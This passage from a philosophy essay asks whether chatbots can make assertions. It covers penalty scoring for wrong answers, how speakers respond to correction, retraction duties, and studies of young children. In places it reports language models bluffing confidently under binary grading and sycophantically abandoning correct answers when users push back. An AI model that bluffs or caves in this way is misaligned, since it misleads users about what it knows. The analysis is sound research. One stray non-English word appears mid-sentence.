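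The problem is clearest if the clerk doesn't care whether the traveller catches his train, because then nothing she wants or needs depends on his believing her. The best reply is that sanctionability is a capacity. The clerk is open to sanction even when the person in front of her can't hurt her, just as a wine glass is fragile even while it stands on a thick carpet. In the rest of her life, losing credibility would be bad for her in the ordinary way.

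A dying speaker is an even harder case for this reply. English and American courts usually exclude reports of what somebody said out of court, but they have long been willing to admit a murder victim's dying statement about who attacked him. The victim will have no later conversations in which distrust could harm him. Yet the law treats his statement as a claim that may be true or false and that can be used to convict someone. Anyone who says he is open to sanction has to appeal to the kind of being he is or the life he has led, rather than to anything that could now happen to him.

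I think the appeal to capacity saves the condition as a test of who can take part in assertion, and the condition still excludes chatbots if they have no life in which distrust is bad for them. But the appeal weakens the idea that harm to the speaker explains why the norm binds. The norm binds the clerk when she names the platform, even though she faces no such harm at that moment. A more natural explanation is that it binds her because she belongs to the practice and can do what it requires, such as checking the platform and correcting herself. That leaves open whether someone could belong to the practice in this way without ever being open to harm. Small children might be an example, if they really have as little to lose as Williams and Bayne suppose.

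### A penalty that harms nobody

The case for the third condition relied on a contrast between giving a speaker a reason to take care and adjusting a mechanism. Some penalties fit neither description well. For example, earlier versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, took off marks for wrong answers but not for blanks, so that candidates had less to gain from guessing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) want developers to test language models in a similar way. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can't do better by abstaining, since even a wild guess might earn the point. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed worked like this. They argue that optimising models for such tests teaches them to bluff. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3,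 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They propose instead that the instructions state a threshold *t*. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer will cost it *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A correct answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score from answering is

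*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 80 per cent confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70 per cent the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score from answering for a few other combinations.

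| Chance that the answer is correct | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The stated threshold works much like the justification norm of assertion, with a number in place of "reasonable". Anything that picks the option with the higher expected score will obey it, whether or not a low score is bad for whoever gets it. Kalai and colleagues remark that people who invent birthdays outside exams soon embarrass themselves. Losing three points need not be unpleasant for anyone, as embarrassment is, but it can still affect what a model does, because developers train and select models for high scores.

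Penalizing wrong answers can separate two models that would otherwise score the same. Suppose each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first guesses wrongly on 20 and the second on 4, and each leaves the rest blank. Without a penalty, both score 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first scores 60 − 60 = 0 and the second scores 60 − 12 = 48.

Butlin and Viebahn could object that this is no different from the thermometer's button, except that it involves arithmetic. They would have a good case for penalties that developers apply only in training, since those work by changing the model's parameters. A threshold in the instructions is different because the model receives it before answering. The model can answer a question at *t* = 0.5 and decline the same question at *t* = 0.9 with no change to its parameters. This is more like telling the clerk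 that today she must be certain of a platform before naming it than like repairing her. Whether a given model behaves this way has to be tested, and DeepSeek-V3 failed to follow the much easier instruction to answer only if it knew.

So a penalty can govern what a speaker claims without harming the speaker. This undermines the argument that a penalty that doesn't harm the speaker is only recalibration, though it doesn't prove that the penalty is a sanction in the sense that matters for assertion.

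### Whether AI systems have interests

If a sanction must be bad for the speaker, chatbots can be sanctioned only if they have interests. In a paper accepted in April 2024, Butlin and Viebahn saw little reason to think that the chatbots of the time were conscious or cared about anything. Williams and Bayne mention two other philosophers, Gubelmann and Browning, who also stress that language models have no interests of their own. Chatbots have become far more capable since then, but better answers are not in themselves evidence of interests, because a chess program can beat every human player without seeming to mind losing.

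Evidence from inside the models is suggestive at most. Williams and Bayne describe work by Todd and colleagues (2023), who found compact internal states in language models, called function vectors, that stand for a task such as translating a text into Spanish or naming a country's capital. By manipulating such a state, the researchers could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may play part of the role that intentions play in people. That would be only a step towards caring, since a clerk can read platform numbers aloud without caring whether she finishes.

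Behaviour is hard to interpret too. Suppose a chatbot playing a game gives up points whenever the instructions say that winning them will cause it pain, or gives better answers when a user promises a tip. One explanation is that the chatbot wants to avoid pain and get money. Another is that it learned from a vast amount of text in which people do both, and continues the conversation accordingly. The second explanation is at least as good when the chatbot has no way to receive money. If threats or tips made no difference, that wouldn't show that the chatbot has no interests either, since it might care about other things or not believe the offer. Such behaviour can show whether a promised reward or penalty affects what the chatbot says, but the third condition is not about that.

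Having some interests also wouldn't be enough, because the condition requires that losing *credibility* be bad for the speaker. A future system might suffer whenever a conversation ended and care about nothing else. Users' distrust would harm it only if it led them to stop talking, and some might keep chatting for fun. The system would have as much reason to flatter users as to tell them the truth, if either kept them talking.

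A system that cared whether its users had true beliefs would look like a much better candidate, since it would resemble the clerk who wants the traveller to catch his train. But the generous reading of "bad for the speaker" then has the odd consequence that a speaker who cared only about the truth of other people's beliefs would, at least in the short term, have reason to welcome their distrust whenever she deserved it. If the clerk names the wrong platform and the traveller doubts her, his doubt helps him catch the train, which is what she wants. It may be bad for her later, if he also doubts her when she is right.

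## What counts as responding appropriately to correction

The traveller's doubt helps him only if the clerk responds to it sensibly. Suppose he tells her that the departure board shows platform 6. She might look again and find out which of them is right. If she shrugs, or says "Six, then" without looking, he is no better informed than before he asked. Only the clerk who looks again seems to be, in Williams and Bayne's phrase, "appropriately responsive to correction". This test doesn't depend on what she stands to lose, so it avoids the dispute about interests. But it needs more detail, because a speaker can go wrong at several points between hearing a correction and acting on it.

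### From challenge to lasting revision

Nadia tells her brother Omar that their flight leaves on Tuesday the 14th. He replies, "The 14th is a Wednesday." To respond well, she has to notice that he is challenging her. That is easy here, but she might mistake "How do you know that?" for idle curiosity. She may also apologise, thinking she is being challenged, when Omar asks about the date only because he has forgotten it.

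Next she has to work out which claim is at issue, because Omar's remark implies that she has the day or the date wrong but doesn't show which. If she keeps Tuesday and changes the date to the 13th without checking the booking, she has accepted his correction but may still turn up at the airport on the wrong day. A child who hears "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" has a similar problem if he thinks "rhinoceros" is the word for the horn.

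Then she has to weigh what Omar says. It counts for a lot if he is reading the date off his phone, and for little if he has the kitchen calendar open at the wrong month. Someone who goes by how loudly he speaks, or by how much she wants to please him, fails at this stage even if she happens to reach the right answer. Weighing can be quick, because if they settled the date an hour ago with the ticket in front of them, she needn't defend it again without a new reason.

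Once Nadia has weighed the challenge, she should act on her conclusion, either by revising her claim or by standing by it. A speaker can fail to do this by repeating a claim out of pride when she sees that her critic is right, or by giving in out of timidity when she sees that he is wrong. If Nadia revises her claim, she should tell Omar and anyone else who is relying on Tuesday, such as their mother, because otherwise they may go on believing the mistake.

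She also has to revise whatever she inferred from the claim. Nadia has booked a taxi for Tuesday morning, and it will come unless she changes the booking, but her packing list can stay as it is. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) models how a conversation can separate what has to change from what can stay. In its example, Shannon says that it is raining, Albert fetches an umbrella and remarks that it is blue, and Shannon then looks out of the window and takes back what she said about the rain. Returning to what they agreed on before her mistake would also lose the colour of the umbrella, while deleting only the rain would keep any conclusion drawn from it. In the model, they instead go back to the point before the mistake and replay everything said since, leaving out whatever depended on the rain. This can be hard work, and Bussière-Caraes and colleagues think that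 people often have to do it together, beginning with something like "Wait, so what are we packing now?"

Finally, the revision has to last. If Nadia tells a neighbour the next morning that they are leaving on Tuesday, she has gone back to her mistake. A chatbot that handles a correction perfectly but gives the old answer in its next conversation also fails this test. The speaker should still be open to revising the answer again, since the correction may itself be mistaken.

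Weighing a correction badly is probably the worst of these failures, because competence at the later stages makes it more harmful. If Omar is wrong and Nadia believes him, she spreads the error further by conscientiously ringing her mother and rebooking the taxi.

### Why giving way is not enough

A speaker who accepts every correction will pass any test that contains only good ones. In language models, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right is called *sycophancy*, and a test of responsiveness has to be able to tell it apart from good judgement. The obvious remedy is to include bad corrections as well. Call a correction *sound* if it gives the speaker good reason to give up the claim, and *unsound* if it doesn't. A speaker's *discrimination* is then

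rate of revising under sound corrections − rate of revising under unsound ones.

Three hypothetical speakers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each receive 100 sound corrections and 100 unsound ones. Ada revises her claim every time. Ben does so after 90 of the sound corrections and 80 of the unsound ones. Cleo does so after 70 of the sound corrections and 10 of the unsound ones.

| Speaker | Revises under sound corrections | Revises under unsound corrections | Discrimination | Questioning every claim helps if the share of true claims is below |
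|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
| Ben | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 53% |
| Cleo | 70% | 10% | 60 points | 87.5% |

Listeners can't tell from Ada's change of mind whether the correction was any good. Someone who never revised anything would also score 0. Ada would still rank first, and Cleo last, if we counted only the good corrections that each speaker accepted.

The score can be negative. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports that its two models dropped about 42% of their right answers under pushback but repaired only about 13% of their wrong ones. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a score of roughly −30 points, if only repairs count as revisions of wrong answers.

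The difference alone also doesn't show how often a speaker revises. Ben's 10-point difference could equally belong to a stubborn speaker who revises after 15% of sound corrections and 5% of unsound ones. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, similarly notes that holding firm and accepting correction are distinct abilities, which a single count of changed answers combines. It is better to report both rates alongside the difference.

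The last column of the table comes from a formula in *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which looks at what happens when users question a model's answers without giving a reason. Let *c* be the rate at which a speaker replaces false claims with true ones when challenged, and *k* the rate at which she gives up true ones. If a share *a* of her claims is true and people question all of them, she repairs (1 − *a*) × *c* and spoils *a* × *k*. The repairs outnumber the losses exactly when

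*a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*).

If all of Cleo's revisions of false claims are repairs, her threshold is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. Suppose that 190 of her 200 claims are true. If people question all 200, she will give up 19 true claims and repair 7 false ones. So constant questioning can make even a speaker with good judgement less accurate, if she was accurate enough to begin with.

This calculation treats a correction as sound whenever the claim was false. That is convenient for researchers, who can look up the right answer, but what is true can differ from what a speaker has good reason to believe, as it can in the norms of assertion. If Omar shows Nadia a misprinted timetable, she may have good reason to give up a true claim. If he contradicts a false one on a whim, she has no reason yet to drop it, though she might do well to check. A passenger who needs to catch the plane cares most about whether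 Nadia ends up with the right day, but whether she *responded appropriately* depends on the reasons she had.

Even a high score doesn't show how the speaker tells good corrections from bad. Nadia might accept Omar's corrections when he speaks calmly, which happens to be when he is right. She would score well, but she would also accept a false correction if someone gave it calmly.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

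Philosophers of moral responsibility face a similar problem with actions, since someone can do the right thing without responding to the reasons for it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a process that is suitably responsive to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to choose and act accordingly.

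Fischer and Ravizza require more for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control* that the reasons a person would recognise have to form an understandable pattern. Suppose a concertgoer would see that 5 million dollars is too much for a ticket, but would not see that 6 million is too much. Something has gone wrong with his grasp of prices, even though he gets one of them right. Something has similarly gone wrong if a person would give up the claim that all swans are white on seeing one black swan, but not on seeing three. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require only that there be some possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts on it.

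A speaker may be good at recognising reasons but bad at acting on them. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Marcia, who is depressed and leaves a friend stranded at the airport. She knows that her promise is a reason to go, but she has trouble getting off the couch. She would go out if her flat were on fire, so she meets Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity. Coates and Swenson still think she is less to blame than Thomas, who breaks the same promise to watch a film he has already seen. They propose that reactivity comes in degrees, depending on how different the circumstances would have to be for the person to act on a sufficient reason. A similar case involving correction might be a scientist who can see that a critic has refuted her best-known result but can't bring herself to say so unless patients' lives depend on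 it.

The opposite case is a trainee who withdraws a claim as soon as he sees a flaw in it, but misses most flaws because he knows no statistics. He has excellent reactivity but poor receptivity. Ada needn't have either capacity, though she may look like an extreme version of him. Reactivity means acting *on a reason*, and someone who gives way to everything may not be acting on reasons.

The scientist and the trainee could get the same discrimination score, because both would rarely revise after a sound correction. One way to tell them apart is to show each the same correction addressed to somebody else. The scientist will say that a colleague who received it ought to withdraw the result, whereas the trainee will see nothing wrong with the result. One could test a chatbot the same way by presenting the exchange in a new conversation as a dispute between two strangers.

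Todd and Tognazzini raise an objection to Fischer and Ravizza that also applies to any average score. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony is responsive to reasons in general, but he can't see that your pain is a reason not to slap you, so it seems unfair to blame him. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that such an odd pattern isn't understandable, they have to excuse him for slapping other people too, even though he sees why he shouldn't. As one repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

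Suppose a man weighs corrections carefully unless they come from his younger sister. If she made only two of the 200 corrections in his test, his score will hardly show it. He may be able to listen to her but refuse out of pride. But if he can't recognize a reason in anything she says, his excellent record with everyone else is no ground for expecting him to respond to her. A chatbot might have a similar gap in a language or subject, which would show up only in a test that covered that language or subject.

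### Taking back a claim

A speaker who changes her mind in response to a good correction still has to deal with what she said before. In *Making sense of relative truth*, MacFarlane (2005) considers that making an assertion might commit her to withdrawing it if someone shows it to be untrue, justifying it when someone appropriately challenges it, and accepting responsibility if someone relies on it and it proves untrue.

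MacFarlane thinks everyone should accept the commitment to withdraw. He imagines a speaker who concedes that her claim wasn't true but adds, "I stand by what I said anyway." If she kept this up, people would stop regarding what she said as assertions, though they might still find it a useful source of information, as they do a thermometer. He is less sure about the commitment to justify. A speaker who sticks to her claim while admitting that she can't answer some very good objections would be frustrating to talk to, but she might still be asserting things.

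This makes it much easier to count as an asserter than to respond appropriately. Cleo ignores 30 sound corrections out of 100, but that alone doesn't disqualify her as an asserter. Indifference to an error that she herself admits would disqualify a speaker. The commitment to withdraw also doesn't prevent a speaker from giving way too easily, since Ada will easily keep it while abandoning every true claim that anyone questions.

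Some philosophers deny that there is a general duty to retract false claims. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues report an objection from Teresa Marques about matters of taste. At five, Malena says that bubblegum ice cream is the tastiest. At 75 she prefers pistachio, but nobody expects her to take back what she said as a child. The example matters to MacFarlane because he wants to explain claims whose truth depends on who assesses them and when. It is a weaker objection to a duty to retract a plain factual error that somebody still relies on, such as the wrong day for a flight.

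Retracting is also more than changing one's mind. In another of Bussière-Caraes and colleagues' examples, Shannon tells people that Albert will arrive in 15 minutes. He then texts her that he is stuck at work, but she says nothing until someone asks about him an hour later, when she casually mentions the text. She has had the right belief for most of that hour, while everyone else has been waiting for Albert. A retraction normally has to reach the people who heard the claim, or at least be available to them. It doesn't erase the claim, so Shannon still couldn't say that she had never told anyone Albert was coming, but it does keep her from contradicting herself. A chatbot that answers "Sydney" and later "Canberra" contradicts itself unless it takes back the first answer.

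A speaker who retracts a claim admits a mistake and leaves her audience to sort out what followed from it. The more that depends on the claim, the more they may resist the retraction. But if she keeps quiet and they find out, they may trust her less.

### Why honesty doesn't require a retraction

One natural rule of honesty would not have required Shannon to speak up, as *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) shows with a formal model. In the paper's example, a client asks a legal assistant how long she has to appeal a decision. The assistant relies on an outdated rule and says 30 days, but the true deadline is 15. Later the assistant learns the current rule, while the client still believes the old one. The assistant can tell her that the earlier answer was false or keep silent.

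The rule forbids asserting something that one doesn't believe at the time of speaking. The proof that it never requires a retraction is short.

1. The assistant believed in the 30 days when giving the answer, so the answer was honest. Since the model judges each utterance by the speaker's beliefs at the time, learning the current rule later can't turn it into a lie.
2. The model offers a retraction only to a speaker who no longer believes the claim, so retracting it would be honest too.
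3. Keeping silent adds no utterance, and therefore no dishonest one.

The assistant thus keeps the rule either way. Icard and colleagues add a duty of *persistent honesty* to forbid the silence. A speaker breaks this duty if she no longer believes what she told someone, thinks the other person would still find it credible, and doesn't retract it. If the assistant thinks the client wouldn't find the 30 days credible, the duty doesn't apply because there is no false belief to correct.

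They compare this duty with a consequentialist rule, which permits only the options with the best total outcome. Missing the deadline counts as −3. A timely retraction prevents this harm, so the consequentialist rule requires it too. In a variant, the assistant discovers the mistake after the deadline for appealing has passed. The outcome is then −3 whatever the assistant does, so the consequentialist rule permits silence, but persistent honesty still forbids it. The two rules may differ less in real life than in the model, which counts no harm except the missed deadline. A client who learns why she missed it might be able to complain or ask for an extension.

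The proof shows only that if speakers have a persistent duty, it doesn't follow from a rule that applies only to utterances when people make them. Someone with a broader idea of honesty could say that honesty already covered the later silence. Icard and colleagues also mention a precedent for such a duty in professional ethics. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law that she has made to a court.

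The model takes the assistant's change of belief as given and leaves out how the assistant weighs the correction. If a colleague points out the new rule and the assistant dismisses the correction, the assistant still believes the 30-day figure, so the model classes the assertion as "maintained" and the assistant breaks neither duty of honesty. If instead the original answer was right and the colleague talks the assistant out of it with a bad argument, persistent honesty requires the assistant to withdraw a true claim. Icard and colleagues leave to future work how speakers revise their beliefs in light of what they observe, as well as any duty to inform oneself before letting an assertion stand.

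## Young children as speakers who are corrected

Williams and Bayne use the term *proto-asserter* for a speaker who has only some features of an asserter, or has them only in part. They apply it to a toddler who can learn that what she calls a dinosaur is a rhinoceros, but who is hardly aware of her own credibility. This standard is much less demanding than a duty to check the facts before letting a claim stand, which would be a lot to ask of a two-year-old. On this view, learning to assert things is like learning to walk, where a child who manages a few hesitant steps is a borderline case of a walker.

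Williams and Bayne quote Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who doubt that it makes sense to call anything a speech act "in part". If Green and Michel are right, assertion doesn't come in degrees, and every child begins to assert things at some definite point, however hard it is to find. Developmental studies can't settle this question, but they show that the abilities that go with assertion generally don't arrive together, and some seem to arrive years after others.

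### Corrections of wording and corrections of claims

In the dinosaur example, the child's mistake could be about the word or about the animal. One child might say "dinosaur" because she thinks it is the word for any large animal with a horn. Another might use the word as adults do, but think that the animal in the picture belongs with the extinct ones in her other book. The carer may say the same thing to both, but only the second child has to change her mind about what the picture shows. Assertoric norms concern what a speaker may present as true, so only the second kind of correction directly tests whether a child responds to them.

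Parents correct both the truth and the grammar of what their children say. But Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents mostly approved or disapproved of a child's statement according to whether it was true, and let bad grammar pass. When a girl called Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother answered "That's right". Another mother objected to the grammatical sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse.

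Parents tend to correct faulty wording less openly. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied conversations with five children between the ages of about two and four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults often repeated a child's faulty utterance in its proper form, and did so at similar rates for mistakes of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax. Clark (2017), in *Why Interaction Promotes Language Acquisition*, puts the number of errors in that study at 7,792. She also gives an example from her own diary. A child not yet two and a half, whose father was carrying them downstairs, called out "Don't fall me downstairs!" He replied, "Oh, I wouldn't drop you downstairs", and the child said, "Don't drop me downstairs." The correction succeeded, but it applied to the wording of a request, since the child had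 made no claim.

Children show that they notice such corrections by repeating the corrected part or saying "yeah" before going on. In a separate study of over 700 occasions on which an adult offered a child a new word, Clark found that the child repeated it straight away 54% of the time and acknowledged it another 9% of the time. Matthew Saxton's experiments in the 1990s suggest that the timing of a correction matters. Children were much more likely to learn that the past tense of the invented verb "pell" was "pold" if an adult supplied it after they made a mistake than if they heard it beforehand.

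The five children also rejected an adult's version when the adult had misunderstood them, which shows that they weren't just echoing what they heard. But a child who wants milk knows better than her father whether she was asking for milk, so she can tell he got it wrong without weighing any evidence.

Some of Clark's transcripts come closer to the dinosaur case. A child of 20 months looks at a picture of owls and says "duck". The mother answers, "Yeah, those are birds", and adds that they are called owls. The child says "birds" and, a little later, "owl". Abe, who is nearly three, says, "A wick is a candle", and his mother replies, "Not exactly. A wick is part of a candle." Abe's sentence sounds like a false claim about how two things are related, but he had heard the word "wick" only a moment before, so he may have been guessing what it meant.

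These studies give Williams and Bayne good evidence that toddlers learn from correction. They are much weaker evidence that toddlers respond to assertoric norms, because Chouinard and Clark counted language errors rather than false statements. A better test would be how a two-year-old responds when she says Daddy is upstairs and her sister tells her he is in the garden.

### Knowing whose mistake it is

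Children's reactions to other people's false statements are more informative. At 16 months, infants look longer at someone who calls an object by the wrong name. In their third year, children who hear that Peter is eating the cake, when he is eating a carrot, will say, "No! He's not!" However, a child could do this just by comparing the sentence with the scene and objecting whenever they differ, without thinking that the speaker has done something wrong.

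Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Done wrong or said wrong?*, tried to rule this out by comparing statements with orders. Suppose a toy cow is cooking an egg. If a toy elephant says, "The cow is cooking the carrot", the elephant has made a mistake. But if the elephant told the cow to cook the carrot, and the cow agreed, the mistake is the cow's. The words fail to match the deed in both cases, so a child who only looks for a mismatch can't tell which animal to criticise. Rakoczy and Tomasello showed three scenes of each sort to 24 two-year-olds, aged 26 months on average, and 24 children who had just turned three or were about to. They recorded whom the children corrected or told off.

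| Share of scenes in which children protested | Two-year-olds | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| False statement: protest at the speaker | 13% | 47% |
| False statement: protest at the actor | 10% | 15% |
| Disobeyed order: protest at the speaker | 0% | 3% |
| Disobeyed order: protest at the actor | 25% | 60% |

(The percentages include children who merely showed or gave a puppet the right object, which Rakoczy and Tomasello left out of their statistical tests.)

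The three-year-olds mostly blamed the right puppet, though eight of the 24 never protested at a speaker who said something false. The two-year-olds blamed the right puppet when an order was disobeyed, but after a false statement they were about as likely to protest at one puppet as at the other. They did protest at the speaker more often after false statements than after orders, which may be a first sign that they distinguish the two. Rakoczy and Tomasello suggest that protesting at a puppet takes some confidence, and that toddlers have more experience of the consequences of disobeying orders.

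Rakoczy and Tomasello found that at about three, children treat a false statement as the speaker's fault. This is stronger evidence than Williams and Bayne take from the paper, which they cite for the view that young children have a "rudimentary grasp" of the norms of assertion. Rakoczy and Tomasello use that phrase only for the earlier studies.

A later experiment supports this only in part. Lohse, Gräfenhain and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts*, had 16 four-year-olds catch toys at the bottom of a slide. In a failed prediction, a puppet said something like "I think the hedgehog will slide the bird", the child put a nest at the bottom, and a fish came down. The children criticised the speaker more often after failed predictions than after disobeyed orders. After failed predictions, though, they didn't criticise the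 speaker significantly more often than the hedgehog, and many of their protests could have been aimed at either. Lohse and colleagues conclude from this and a second study that four-year-olds do hold speakers to their predictions. In older experiments with more complicated instructions, children as old as five or six blamed the listener even when the speaker had been too vague to follow. Three-year-olds' competence may therefore be limited to simple cases.

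These results don't show which norm the children apply. The elephant's statement was both false and unjustified, since the elephant could have looked, so a child who followed either the truth norm or the justification norm would object. An experiment to separate the two norms would need a puppet that says something false on excellent evidence, or something true by a lucky guess, as in the experiments with adults about Maria's watch.

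Children also enforce the rules of games. When a puppet makes a wrong move, a two-year-old may say, "No! Not in this hole!", while a three-year-old may appeal to a rule: "No! It does not go like this!" In *Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers*, Köymen, Lieven and colleagues (2014) studied how children enforce rules with each other, first in 48 pairs of three- and five-year-olds and then in 48 pairs of five- and seven-year-olds. In some pairs, one child had learned to sort toys by colour and the other by shape, so they were bound to disagree. In the others, both children knew both rules, and a move that broke one rule might be fine under the other. The three-year-olds were less selective about when they objected. They also tended to present their rule as a fact, more like "It works like this" than "You must do it like this".

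This may show little about assertion. Brinck, a philosopher, questions whether children's awareness of game rules is enough to explain how they come to grasp norms in general. The inventors of a sorting game can decide whether green goes with green, but they could hardly decide that assertions should be false, because nobody would then have a reason to listen.

By about five, some children also distinguish between a false claim and a harmful one. Fedra and Schmidt (2018), in *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, had a toy elephant call a spoon a cat, or make a similar mistake, in front of 24 children. Everyone knew beforehand that if the elephant said something wrong, an adult would take away either an owl's beloved gems or a ball of paper that nobody wanted. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), the children rated the false claim 3.29 on average if the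 owl lost her gems and 2.54 if only the paper was taken. However, only eight of the 24 rated the harmful claim as worse. In a second experiment, in which the claims always led to harm, children judged the puppet more severely if it had intended the harm.

Someone can understand a norm without being bound by it, as a scholar of foreign traffic law does. But the three-year-old who tells off the elephant is bound by the norm, because she też makes statements to the same people. If she says that the cow is cooking the carrot, the elephant can fairly raise the same objection to her.

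### Changing one's mind for a good reason

Criticising someone else's mistake is easier than giving up one's own. To test whether children can give up their own mistakes for good reasons, researchers have to offer them bad reasons as well. *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons* (Schleihauf, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) reports two such studies of German children. In the first, of 58 children, four- and five-year-olds told good reasons from bad ones, but three-year-olds didn't. In the second, 131 four- and five-year-olds considered both how good the reasons for changing their minds were and how strong their own evidence was. This is sensible, since a child who thinks the cat is in the kitchen has more reason to hold out against her brother if she saw it go in than if she only heard a noise.

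A third study in *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons*, with 80 American children of the same ages, found that they also consider reasons about reasons. For instance, learning that her brother had his eyes shut wouldn't tell the girl where the cat is, but it should lead her to give less weight to what he says. A child who allows for this is doing more than counting how many people disagree with her.

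Four-year-olds are still learning to respond reasonably to disagreement. *Children's developing ability to adjust their beliefs reasonably in light of disagreement* (Langenhoff, Engelmann and Srinivasan, 2023) reports two experiments with 218 participants, who were American children aged four to nine and adults. Each participant formed a belief and then met someone who disagreed, with evidence that was weaker, stronger or equally good. Older participants were more likely to keep their belief when the other person's evidence was weaker, change it when that evidence was stronger and suspend judgement when the two were equal. Children aged four to six reliably suspended judgement only in the sense that they looked for more information, though that may be the more useful response anyway.

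Philosophers disagree about whether such changes of mind are enough for rationality. Blakey, Dow and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective belief revision before the age of reason*, describe the view that a rational thinker must also be able to reflect on her reasons, and that children can't do this until they are about six. They challenge this view with a study that looked for a basic form of reflection in 93 children aged three to six. Both sides are partly right about assertion. A speaker can revise a claim for a good reason without stating the reason, but people also expect her to explain why she thinks something is true. Clark reports that children learn to understand "why" only after "what", "where" and "who", and that they seldom give fitting answers to kinds of question they don't yet understand. Toddlers may therefore be able to correct a claim before they can explain why they think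 it is true.

These experiments also measured only what children came to believe. They don't show whether the girl would go back and correct herself if she had already told her grandmother that the cat was in the kitchen.

### What a child has to lose

Sanctionability requires a speaker who notices how much other people trust her. Children of about five notice what others think of them, at least in some ways. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested 96 children averaging just under five years old. In one task, each child needed one more sticker to finish a picture and could take it from a set meant for another child. Children stole in 24% of trials when they were alone and in 4% when a child from another group was watching. In another task, they could give away a spare sticker, and did so in 28% of trials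 with an audience and 11% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 14 chimpanzees in a similar experiment stole and helped about equally often whether or not another chimpanzee was watching.

However, these children were protecting a reputation for being good rather than for being right, and the two can conflict. *Being honest won't pay* (2025) describes an experiment in which children of about five kept most of their stickers for themselves. When another child asked how many they had given away, they exaggerated because they cared what that child thought of them. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* reviews other studies with mixed effects. Telling five-year-olds that they have a good reputation to keep up makes them less likely to cheat in a guessing game, but telling three- to five-year-olds that they have a reputation for being smart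 makes them more dishonest. So evidence that a child cares about her reputation doesn't show that she is sensitive to her credibility, let alone that this sensitivity makes her more truthful.

Concern for reputation may begin earlier, but the evidence is mixed. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes. Sonja Vogt and colleagues had found no such effect in *Eye Spots Do Not Increase Altruism in Children* (2015). Even if the effect is real, a child could become more generous at the sight of eyes without having any idea of what people think of her. When researchers ask children directly, the children don't usually mention worries about reputation before the age of eight. Five-year-olds lie to look generous, but children don't begin to predict that other people will do so until about seven.

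Williams and Bayne seem to concede too much when they write that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for young children. A two-year-old can be in pain and can want things. Suppose she has said "ear hurt" at bedtime every night this week in order to stay up. Tonight her ear really does hurt, and her father tells her to go to sleep. She is worse off because he no longer believes her, even if she doesn't know that this is the reason. Williams and Bayne could reply that parents rely less on what a toddler says than on whether she is hot or crying, so little depends on her credibility. But that would only make the harm smaller and rarer.

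Toddlers, then, mainly lack awareness of their credibility, but they do have interests that losing it could damage. This makes them a poor example of a speaker who belongs to the practice of assertion without being open to harm. It also weakens the analogy with chatbots, which according to Butlin and Viebahn may have some of the required sensitivity but have no interests. Williams and Bayne can still use toddlers to show that a speaker may meet the conditions unevenly, and they never say that chatbots fall short in the same way.

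### Children's evidence in court

Adults sometimes have to decide formally how to treat what a young child says. In criminal courts in England and Wales, the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 lets a person of any age give evidence if she can understand the questions and give answers that the court can understand. Children under 14 may not take the oath, so they give evidence unsworn. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *R v Barker*, a case that depended heavily on the evidence of a girl who was four when the defence questioned her.

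Anyone who wilfully gives false unsworn evidence commits an offence if the same lie on oath would have been perjury. The maximum penalty is normally six months in prison and a fine of £1,000, but for a child under 14 it is a fine of £250. Since the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales is ten, a nine-year-old who lies to the court can't be guilty of the offence.

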